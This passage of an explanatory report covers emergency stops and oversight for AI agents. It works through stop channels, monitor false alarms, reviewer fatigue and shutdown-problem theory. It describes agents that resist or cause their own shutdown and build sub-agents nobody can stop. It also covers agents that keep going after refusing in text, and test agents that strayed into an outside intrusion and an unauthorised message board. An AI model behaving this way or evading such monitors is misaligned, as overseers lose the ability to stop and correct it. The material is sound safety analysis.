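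The two months between the shutdowns show the risk of dismissing an unexplained stop as a nuisance. Jeffries and colleagues note that the plant's usual support team did not recognise the failures as an attack, and that the plant called in security specialists only after the failures recurred. An unexplained stop may be caused by a faulty part or a careless employee, but it may also be the only visible sign that someone is interfering with the shutdown layer. After the August shutdown, nobody could initially rule out a malicious insider. A log that tied every change to one person's key would have made it easier to determine whether an insider was responsible.

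After the plant found the attackers, its security team changed passwords and introduced login codes, but the attackers intercepted the codes. They also got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded, according to the FBI. Emergency plans and recovery passwords therefore shouldn't be stored on the network that may need recovering.

### Separate credentials and a separate path

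*Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, tells energy companies to separate office networks from control networks, require multifactor authentication and closely manage privileged accounts. These measures also apply to a channel for stopping AI agents.

When the stop channel has its own credentials, no account the agent can log in to can cancel a stop or lock out the supervisor. It is easy to break this separation by mistake. For example, an invoice agent may have access to the finance manager's email. If the stop console sends its login codes to that address, the agent can read them, and so can anyone who has taken over the agent. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own operating instructions, so someone who deceived an agent could also get it to change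 the record of who was in charge.

A separate network path lets a stop command reach the gateway without passing through the agent's server, chat app or internet connection. Without it, an agent that floods its own connection with requests could delay the command, and an attacker who controlled the agent's server could discard it. Status reports can also have their own path. The FBI recommends one-way links for programs that need data from a safety system, so that they can read its status but send nothing back.

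Every extra path gives attackers another way in. The supplier can reduce this risk by limiting the emergency path to commands that stop or restrict an agent. An attacker who broke into it could then interrupt payments but not release them.

A last layer that works differently from the others also helps. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protections such as pressure relief valves, which still work when the safety software has failed. For the invoice agent, a daily payment limit at the bank would do a similar job, provided neither the agent nor the gateway has the password to raise it.

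Shared weaknesses are hard to see on a diagram, so the supplier should occasionally check for them by disconnecting a test agent's server, disabling its login service and asking the duty manager to block the agent's payments. If the manager can't log in, the console probably depends on the same login service.

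## Deciding when to intervene

A stop channel has no effect until a person or program decides to use it. The time between the start of a fault and the stop has four parts, and agents keep acting throughout. If 100 agents each make two tool calls a second, each second of delay allows another 200 calls.

| Stage | What happens | Human decision | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor picks up the fault | 5 s | 5 s |
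| Decision | A person reads the alarm and chooses a response, or software applies a fixed rule | 60 s | 0 s |
| Delivery | The command travels to the gateways | 1 s | 1 s |
| Enforcement | The gateways begin refusing calls | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | | 68 s | 8 s |
| Tool calls made | | 13,600 | 1,600 |

Halving the delivery time would prevent 100 calls, while halving the person's decision time would prevent 6,000. Once the pause is automatic, detection becomes the longest stage. A person can still spend a minute reading the log, but the agents stay paused while they read, so a false alarm leaves 100 agents idle.

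How much the extra minute matters depends on what the agents do. If they are searching a database, 13,600 calls may do no harm. If one call in 100 is a €4,000 payment, the agents pay out €544,000 before a human stops them, compared with €64,000 before an automatic pause.

### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012, and it spent most of that time deciding whether to intervene. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the morning's events.

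Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that activated the new function on the other seven activated the old code there. The old code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

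Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old code. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no link to the order system, so breaching a limit didn't stop orders.

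Technicians then looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. One attempted repair made the problem worse because they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market."

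Operators need a diagnosis to repair a system, but not to stop it. Knight Capital's technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Someone with permission to disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards could have ended the trading within minutes of the market's opening.

Regulators had already required the missing control. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) sets out an SEC rule that brokers must have controls to prevent orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

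The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. It requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability called "kill functionality". This would have done little for Knight, whose orders had already turned into trades. A requirement much more relevant to Knight is that the trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member switches it back on. The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of an event, and monitoring by someone who doesn't report to the trader.

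### Limits and anomaly monitors

A spending or rate limit is the simplest automatic trigger for an AI agent, because software only has to count. If the supplier of the invoice agent caps each agent at €20,000 an hour, the cap limits the loss from any fault, including kinds of fraud that nobody has thought of. But 2,000 agents could pay out €40 million an hour without any of them exceeding its cap, so the supplier also needs a combined limit.

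Some stockbrokers make the same mistake. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms rely on separate controls without considering them together. Others set their limits at unreasonable levels, or don't make sure that temporary increases are reversed. An agent's spending limit could fail in the same way if someone raised it for the year-end rush and forgot to lower it.

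A fraudster who knows the cap can stay below it. An anomaly monitor may catch this by comparing the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If 2% of payments normally go to recently changed account numbers and the share is 30% this morning, something is probably wrong, even if the total is ordinary. The monitor needs a reliable baseline. It may raise false alarms at the end of a quarter, and it will miss a fraud that was already under way when the supplier recorded the baseline.

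An agent's output can also trigger an intervention. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request in text but later carried on with it, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. The agents had usually recognised that the request was unsafe, but their programs did not end the task when they refused. A program could pause the run whenever the model refuses and ask a person whether to continue. This would take few resources, but it would not help when the model never refuses.

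### Predicting a violation a few steps ahead

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to a client. A monitor that checks each action separately could approve all three and miss the leak.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict such violations. Their monitor keeps a running record of three things: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules convert this record into one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). Reading sensitive data puts an agent at mild or higher. If the agent then sends an email, it moves to violated and stays there, because sending an email can't be undone.

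From 285 recorded runs, the researchers estimated how often an agent at each level moves to another level in a single step. An agent at mild stays there 74% of the time, rises to elevated 13% of the time and jumps straight to violated 13% of the time. From elevated, the chance of a violation in the next step is 7%. The probability that an agent at mild commits a violation within two steps is therefore

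0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Continuing in the same way gives about 46% within five steps. The monitor does this calculation separately for each kind of task and intervenes when the result passes a threshold. It can block the action, warn the model or wait for a person's approval.

The calculation uses a Markov chain, which assumes that the next step depends only on the current level, not on how the agent got there. This is only roughly true of the recorded runs, but a version that also used the previous level performed no better in the test.

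On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, with 3.7 steps of warning on average. It raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%.

These results are less impressive given the kind of task. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and worked through 40 simulated tasks of four kinds.

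| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A much cruder rule that flagged every run of the first two kinds at the start and ignored the rest would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Those rates are about the same as the monitor's on its test runs, so the experiment can't show how much the step-by-step tracking adds to knowing the kind of task.

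Some of the violations may be false positives. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent first removed the sensitive parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the figure for communication tasks.

The warning is also too short for a human supervisor to act on. At two tool calls a second, 3.7 steps take less than two seconds, so only an automatic pause could act in time. The monitor is fast enough to trigger one because each check takes less than a microsecond, compared with about 0.6 seconds for each of the language model's steps.

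### Why most alarms are false

More than half of those test runs contained a violation. Harmful sessions are likely to be far rarer in ordinary use, so an alarm there would be less likely to indicate a harmful session.

Suppose a provider screens a million sessions, 10 of which are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

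*r* = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

where *h* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 10 would also raise 1,000 false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. At the rates in SafetyDrift's test, the provider would get about 118,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 12,000 would be real. A test with 34 safe runs is also far too small to establish whether a monitor's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%.

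An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if the response causes little disruption. If a harmful session does €10,000 of damage, a 1% chance of preventing it is worth €100, which is enough to justify pausing one session for a few minutes but not halting the agents of all 2,000 customers. Automatic triggers should therefore start with the smallest response that contains the possible harm, and a broad stop should require stronger evidence.

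Somebody still has to review the alarms. At five minutes each, 1,000 alarms take 83 hours, or about two weeks of work for one person. A second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions could reduce this work. If it catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but two language models might well wrongly flag the same odd but harmless session.

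### What people do when asked to watch

A reviewer who has just dismissed 99 false alarms is more likely to miss a real one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the part of a supervisor's job that is hardest to keep doing well, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own, adds to the problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research in which people accepted an AI recommendation when checking it would have taken more effort than relying on it. It also warns that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent.

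Training and clear rules alone do not solve this. Airlines set criteria for a stable landing approach, such as limits on speed and rate of descent, and pilots who don't meet them are supposed to go around. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a normal landing, so pilots may learn from experience that they can ignore the rule.

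*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best data on how people supervise AI agents. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which everything is approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
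| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy: new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. The most common reason for one was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented it. The data also can't show how many harmful actions users failed to notice. Claude classified the reasons, and almost all the work was programming.

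The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who has switched off approvals is unlikely to watch closely throughout a turn that long.

Users who keep approval prompts on may not check them closely either. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would insert harmless requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, and count how many the reviewer approves.

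Anthropic has since offered an "auto mode", in which software makes most of these decisions. Willison considers it better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

The alternative is to ask for approval less often. Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, where the agent is very uncertain, or where other people are affected. This could greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its general developer service were irreversible, so a reviewer who had to approve only those would see 8 requests in every 1,000 calls. That estimate also comes from Claude, and how well a checkpoint works depends on how accurately its rule picks out the calls that need review.

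A product's checkpoints are often hard to identify from the outside. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and technical documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records its actions, but only 6 clearly described where someone could intervene.

Supervisors can also make the decision before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set conditions for intervention, such as tripwires or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must hand over control. As the situation at Knight got worse, the people there had to decide whether it was bad enough to disconnect. If they had set a condition beforehand, they would only have had to recognise that it had been met. The low rate of go-arounds suggests that the software should apply the condition itself wherever possible, and leave people to decide whether to resume.

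### A thousand cars asking for help

Decisions also take longer when many systems need them at once. This can happen with driverless cars, which request help from a remote operator when they are unsure how to proceed.

The number of operators a fleet keeps busy is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each request takes. If a city has 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, the number of busy operators is 30 times the number of requests those cars make per second.

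- If each car asks once an hour, the fleet occupies about 8 operators. A team of 10 can manage, with short waits.
- If each car asks every five minutes, the fleet occupies 100 operators.

In the second case, only 10 operators are on duty. Requests arrive at 200 a minute and the team can answer 20, so after about seven seconds a new request faces a one-minute wait. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because a waiting car doesn't ask again. By then, about 900 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. Each car waits about 45 minutes for an answer, then drives for four and a half minutes before it needs help again.

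On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that they created a backlog, which left cars waiting on streets that were already congested.

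ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that Waymo's vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The vehicles also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

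The worked example is simpler than the real event, since Waymo has not published how long a request takes or how often its cars make one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote operators intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each request took 30 seconds, those agents could answer each car about once every 21 minutes. If the San Francisco cars alone had each sent a request every five minutes, they would have needed more agents than Waymo had on duty worldwide.

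Staffing for the average hour fails because a power cut makes all the cars uncertain at the same time. Hiring 100 operators for a day that may come once a year is expensive, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of requests the cars send to operators. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars are usually right. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

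The order in which operators respond to stuck cars also matters. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first. If operators treat each car separately, they can spend time on cars that have nowhere to go. Waymo has since told the city that it set up a form of triage, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

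The backlog also affected city dispatchers who wanted to give the cars orders. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The following July, California began requiring a remote operator to answer such calls within 30 seconds. A company can meet that requirement in a crisis only if it has separate staff for emergency calls.

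Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having problems. The company paused it only as the outage persisted and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The length of the queue of cars waiting for help would have been a good trigger for acting sooner. If the company stops accepting passengers once the average wait passes a minute, for instance, cars that are still moving can finish their trips and park before they also need help.

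### Finding the source

A victim can sometimes stop an attack without being able to stop the attacker. Hugging Face stopped an intrusion in July 2026, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test agents. Detection alone therefore delayed OpenAI's own stop by those four days, and a faster stop command could not have shortened that delay.

Operators may know the source of a problem without knowing its scale. Perez notes that the first accounts described a single system that had strayed from its test. Technical reports gave the full number only a month later. Anyone who had acted on the first description might have halted one agent and left hundreds running. In such a case, it is safer to suspend the whole test and then work out which agents were involved.

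The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Monitoring for such messages largely avoids false alarms, because the agents were supposed to work in isolation and even one message would have been good evidence that something was wrong. Developers can set similar tripwires on anything that should never be used, such as a password that no task requires or a network address that no test should contact.

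The European Commission requires trading firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for every order. Firms must also ensure that exchanges and regulators can reach their monitoring staff at any time, and must test their out-of-hours contact procedures. An AI developer could keep a comparable record of every connection its agents make to outside systems, stored where the agents can't alter it. A victim could then call a number that is always staffed, give the time and address of the suspicious traffic, and find out within minutes whether it came from that developer. The victim would still have to guess which developer to call, unless developers shared one contact point whose staff could check with all of them.

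## Whether the AI system accepts being stopped

A stop outside the model works whatever the agent does, as long as the agent can't reach the point where the stop is enforced. This is harder to guarantee when agents can run programs, change settings and message the people in charge of them, so whether an agent has a reason to interfere starts to matter. Simpler systems don't raise this problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent it.

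When researchers in this field say that an agent "wants" or "prefers" an outcome, they usually mean only that it reliably chooses that outcome over the alternatives. The arguments below do not depend on whether a machine has feelings about being switched off.

### Reasons to avoid a stop and reasons to seek one

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid its off switch even without a survival instinct because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that the same is true of almost any goal, since an agent usually achieves more of it by continuing to run.

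Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reason to resist being stopped is only one among several. An agent may also give weight to what people want, and could then accept being stopped on balance. The strength of the pressure to resist therefore depends on the agent's other goals.

A natural remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the invoice agent expects 100 points for a full day's work and *c* points if someone stops it and it shuts down properly. The chance of a stop is 20%, and the agent could raise or lower it with 5 points' worth of effort.

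| The agent's choice | Chance of a stop | Points without a stop | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about the stop | 20% | 100 | 80 + 0.2*c* |
| Make a stop less likely | 10% | 95 | 85.5 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a stop more likely | 30% | 95 | 66.5 + 0.3*c* |

The agent does best by making a stop less likely if *c* is below 55, and more likely if *c* is above 135. Between these values, it leaves the decision to its supervisors. This range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by interfering. If it loses half a point, the range runs from 95.5 to 103.5. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that a reward below some threshold gives an agent reason to prevent a stop, and a reward above another threshold gives it reason to cause one.

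*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that seek their own shutdown. Given access to its own off-button, such an agent would press it, so one that became capable enough to escape control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. This makes it a kind of tripwire for dangerous capabilities. But an agent that can't press the button itself could misbehave until somebody else does, so the defence is weakest for an agent that finds it easier to provoke people than to reach the button.

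### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to a stop by compensating it exactly. Let *W* be the agent's score for ordinary work and *S* its score for shutting down properly. Without a stop the agent gets *W*. With a stop it gets *S* + *f*, where, in the version that Soares and colleagues examine,

*f* = E[*W* | no stop] − E[*S* | stop].

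E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. If the agent expects 100 points from its work and 10 from shutting down, the compensation is 90. If a large new job raises the expected points from work to 300, the compensation rises to 290, whereas a fixed reward would now be far too low. Once a stop arrives, the agent can no longer change *f*, so it can gain only by shutting down properly. Before then, it won't give up even a hundredth of a point to make a stop more or less likely.

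Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its job. Utility indifference meets the first requirement and roughly meets the last, but it has two serious faults.

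One concerns sub-agents. The invoice agent might need an extra second to build a sub-agent that obeys stop commands, which would leave it slightly less time for ordinary work. If nobody can stop the sub-agent, *S* falls, perhaps by a great deal, but *f* rises by the same amount. The agent therefore saves the second and builds a sub-agent that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will accept any loss in the ability to shut down, however large, for even the smallest gain in ordinary work. This is a bad property for agents that start other agents, as many now do.

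The other fault is that the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could first arrange to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails. It would then keep running only after heads, so E[*W* | no stop] is 10, and the compensation makes the stopped cases worth 10 as well. By the same reasoning, the agent would want to prevent a stop that would otherwise follow good news. An invoice agent with this flaw might gamble with a customer's money and arrange to be shut down if the bet failed.

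Soares and colleagues think calculating the expectations differently might fix the second fault. They consider the first harder to fix because compensating the agent for whatever it loses is central to the method.

### How interruptions bias a learner

Unlike the agents above, which understand the button from the start, other agents may learn to avoid it without understanding it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward, and an interruption usually means less reward.

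Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying one in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. If we compare only the two jobs, carrying now averages 0.5, which is less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person was trying to protect the robot, not to teach it to stay inside, but its learning algorithm treated the interruptions as part of the task.

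Orseau and Armstrong's answer is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own decision. In a situation that calls for one, the agent takes the supervisor's action with probability *θ* and its own with probability 1 − *θ*. The agent is safely interruptible if it nevertheless learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. To state this exactly, take any moment *t* in a history that includes interruptions. Let *V*\* be the value of the best possible behaviour from then on without further interruptions, and *V* the value of the agent's own behaviour on the same terms. The requirement is that

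*V*\* − *V* → 0 as *t* → ∞,

while *θ* rises to 1. A weaker version asks only that the average gap disappear.

Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, both move the estimate a little towards a target:

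- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the value of the **best** next action
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × the value of the next action **actually taken**

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less.

An example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the difference. An agent can stay in one room for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second room, where every step, including the move, gives a reward of 1. With *γ* = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …) and moving is worth 2. A supervisor then interrupts the agent half the time in the second room, making it take an action that gives no reward for one step.

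Q-learning's target for moving is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the value of the best next action hasn't changed. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one. The average is at most 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so the Sarsa agent stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

The modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, makes only a small change. When a supervisor overrides the agent, Safe-Sarsa updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence does not by itself rule out the property.

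The guarantee holds only if the learner keeps exploring. If a supervisor interrupted it every time it reached some situation, it would never find out what lay beyond, so *θ* has to approach 1 slowly. Under one permitted schedule, *θ* = 1 − 1/log *t*, a press of the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Other schedules fail less often, but an emergency stop that fails by design is hard to accept. In a deployed system, it makes more sense for the stop to work every time, even if the agent learns less about the situations where people stop it.

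It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open what to do about a stop that the agent knows is coming, such as one at two o'clock every night. A good agent should prepare for such a stop rather than act as if it won't happen.

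### The off-switch game

An agent might also have a positive reason to keep its off switch working, if the supervisor knows something that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a model of this. A robot is considering an action with value *U* to a human. It tries to maximise that value but is unsure what it is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average.
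- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to allow it or switch the robot off.

A human who knows *U* and makes no mistakes allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. In every possible case max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average must be at least as large as both of their averages:

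E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether *U* is positive or negative, because the human's decision can then prevent a mistake.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a batch of bills. It estimates a 90% chance that they are genuine, in which case paying them is worth €10,000 to the company. Otherwise they are fraudulent, and paying them costs €20,000. The expected value of paying at once is 0.9 × €10,000 − 0.1 × €20,000 = €7,000. The expected value of waiting for a perfect supervisor is 0.9 × €10,000 = €9,000, because the supervisor would block the payment if the bills were fraudulent.

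Real supervisors make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of batch it is, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is at least 7 only if *e* is at most 2/11, or about 18%. The maximum acceptable error rate is lower for a more confident agent.

| Agent's confidence that the bills are genuine | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
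|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

In the first row, an error-prone supervisor's mistakes lose 11 points, 9 from blocking genuine bills and 2 from letting fraud through. Unnecessary stops therefore do the most to weaken the agent's reason to wait. A supervisor who approves everything gives the agent no reason to wait, because waiting is then worth exactly 7, the same as acting at once. An approval gate with a tired reviewer catches little and also removes the agent's incentive to respect it.

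Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the case where the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

*π*′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if overrulings were random. Deferring is worthwhile when the agent is unsure and the human's decisions track what is good for her, but not when the agent is confident and the human is unreliable. Not deferring is sometimes the right result. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

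*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes from a related model that, if the human's rationality is limited, an agent that fails to account for uncertainty may disable its own off switch. However, developers can't just make an agent as unsure as possible, because it would then be no good at choosing actions to propose. The original model also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. An agent that could learn about *U* another way would have less need to wait for the human's decision.

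### When the agent is wrong about what it is unsure of

The off-switch game relies on the agent being uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when it isn't. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader approach in which an agent learns a person's goals by observing what the person does.

In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the agent is aware of its own uncertainty, as the theory requires. But there is a 10% chance that its programmers have made a sign error that causes it to value the −50 outcome at 54. An agent with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

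In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the risky action is a disaster. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is at most

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This policy yields a value of 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

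The hard-coded stop also fails if the agent can avoid the situation where the command applies. Carey therefore argues for systems whose shutdown depends on one small, verified module being correct, rather than on the agent's entire understanding of human goals. This seems right for an emergency stop, since people use it when something has gone wrong, and the fault may well be in that understanding.

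### Three shutdown theorems

Thornley asked how general the difficulty is. His theorems concern an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause the press. In rough terms, he proves the following:

1. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite outcome will try to cause it.
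2. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Each theorem has conditions, most of which look innocuous. One is that adding a third option doesn't change which of two others the agent prefers. An engineer who wants a stoppable agent has to make it violate at least one condition, so the conditions also serve as a list of places to look for a solution.

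Thorstad especially doubts the first theorem's condition that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, so that interfering with the button matters to the agent only for its effects. His counterexample is his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also gives the agent information, because people seldom order an emergency stop without a reason.

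Thornley replies that this kind of obedience is hard to train reliably because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human judgements. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user has resisted, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user hasn't. Both sides have a point. The theorems leave open whether a well-trained agent will resist, but the dog example doesn't rule out that the training would fail in situations nobody tried.

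A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which Thorstad also examines, covers situations that an agent did not meet in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training settles the agent's goals only for the situations it has met, and that every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down or carry on in any of several ways. For every set of goals that favours shutting down, swapping two rewards produces another that favours carrying on. The more ways there are to carry on, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

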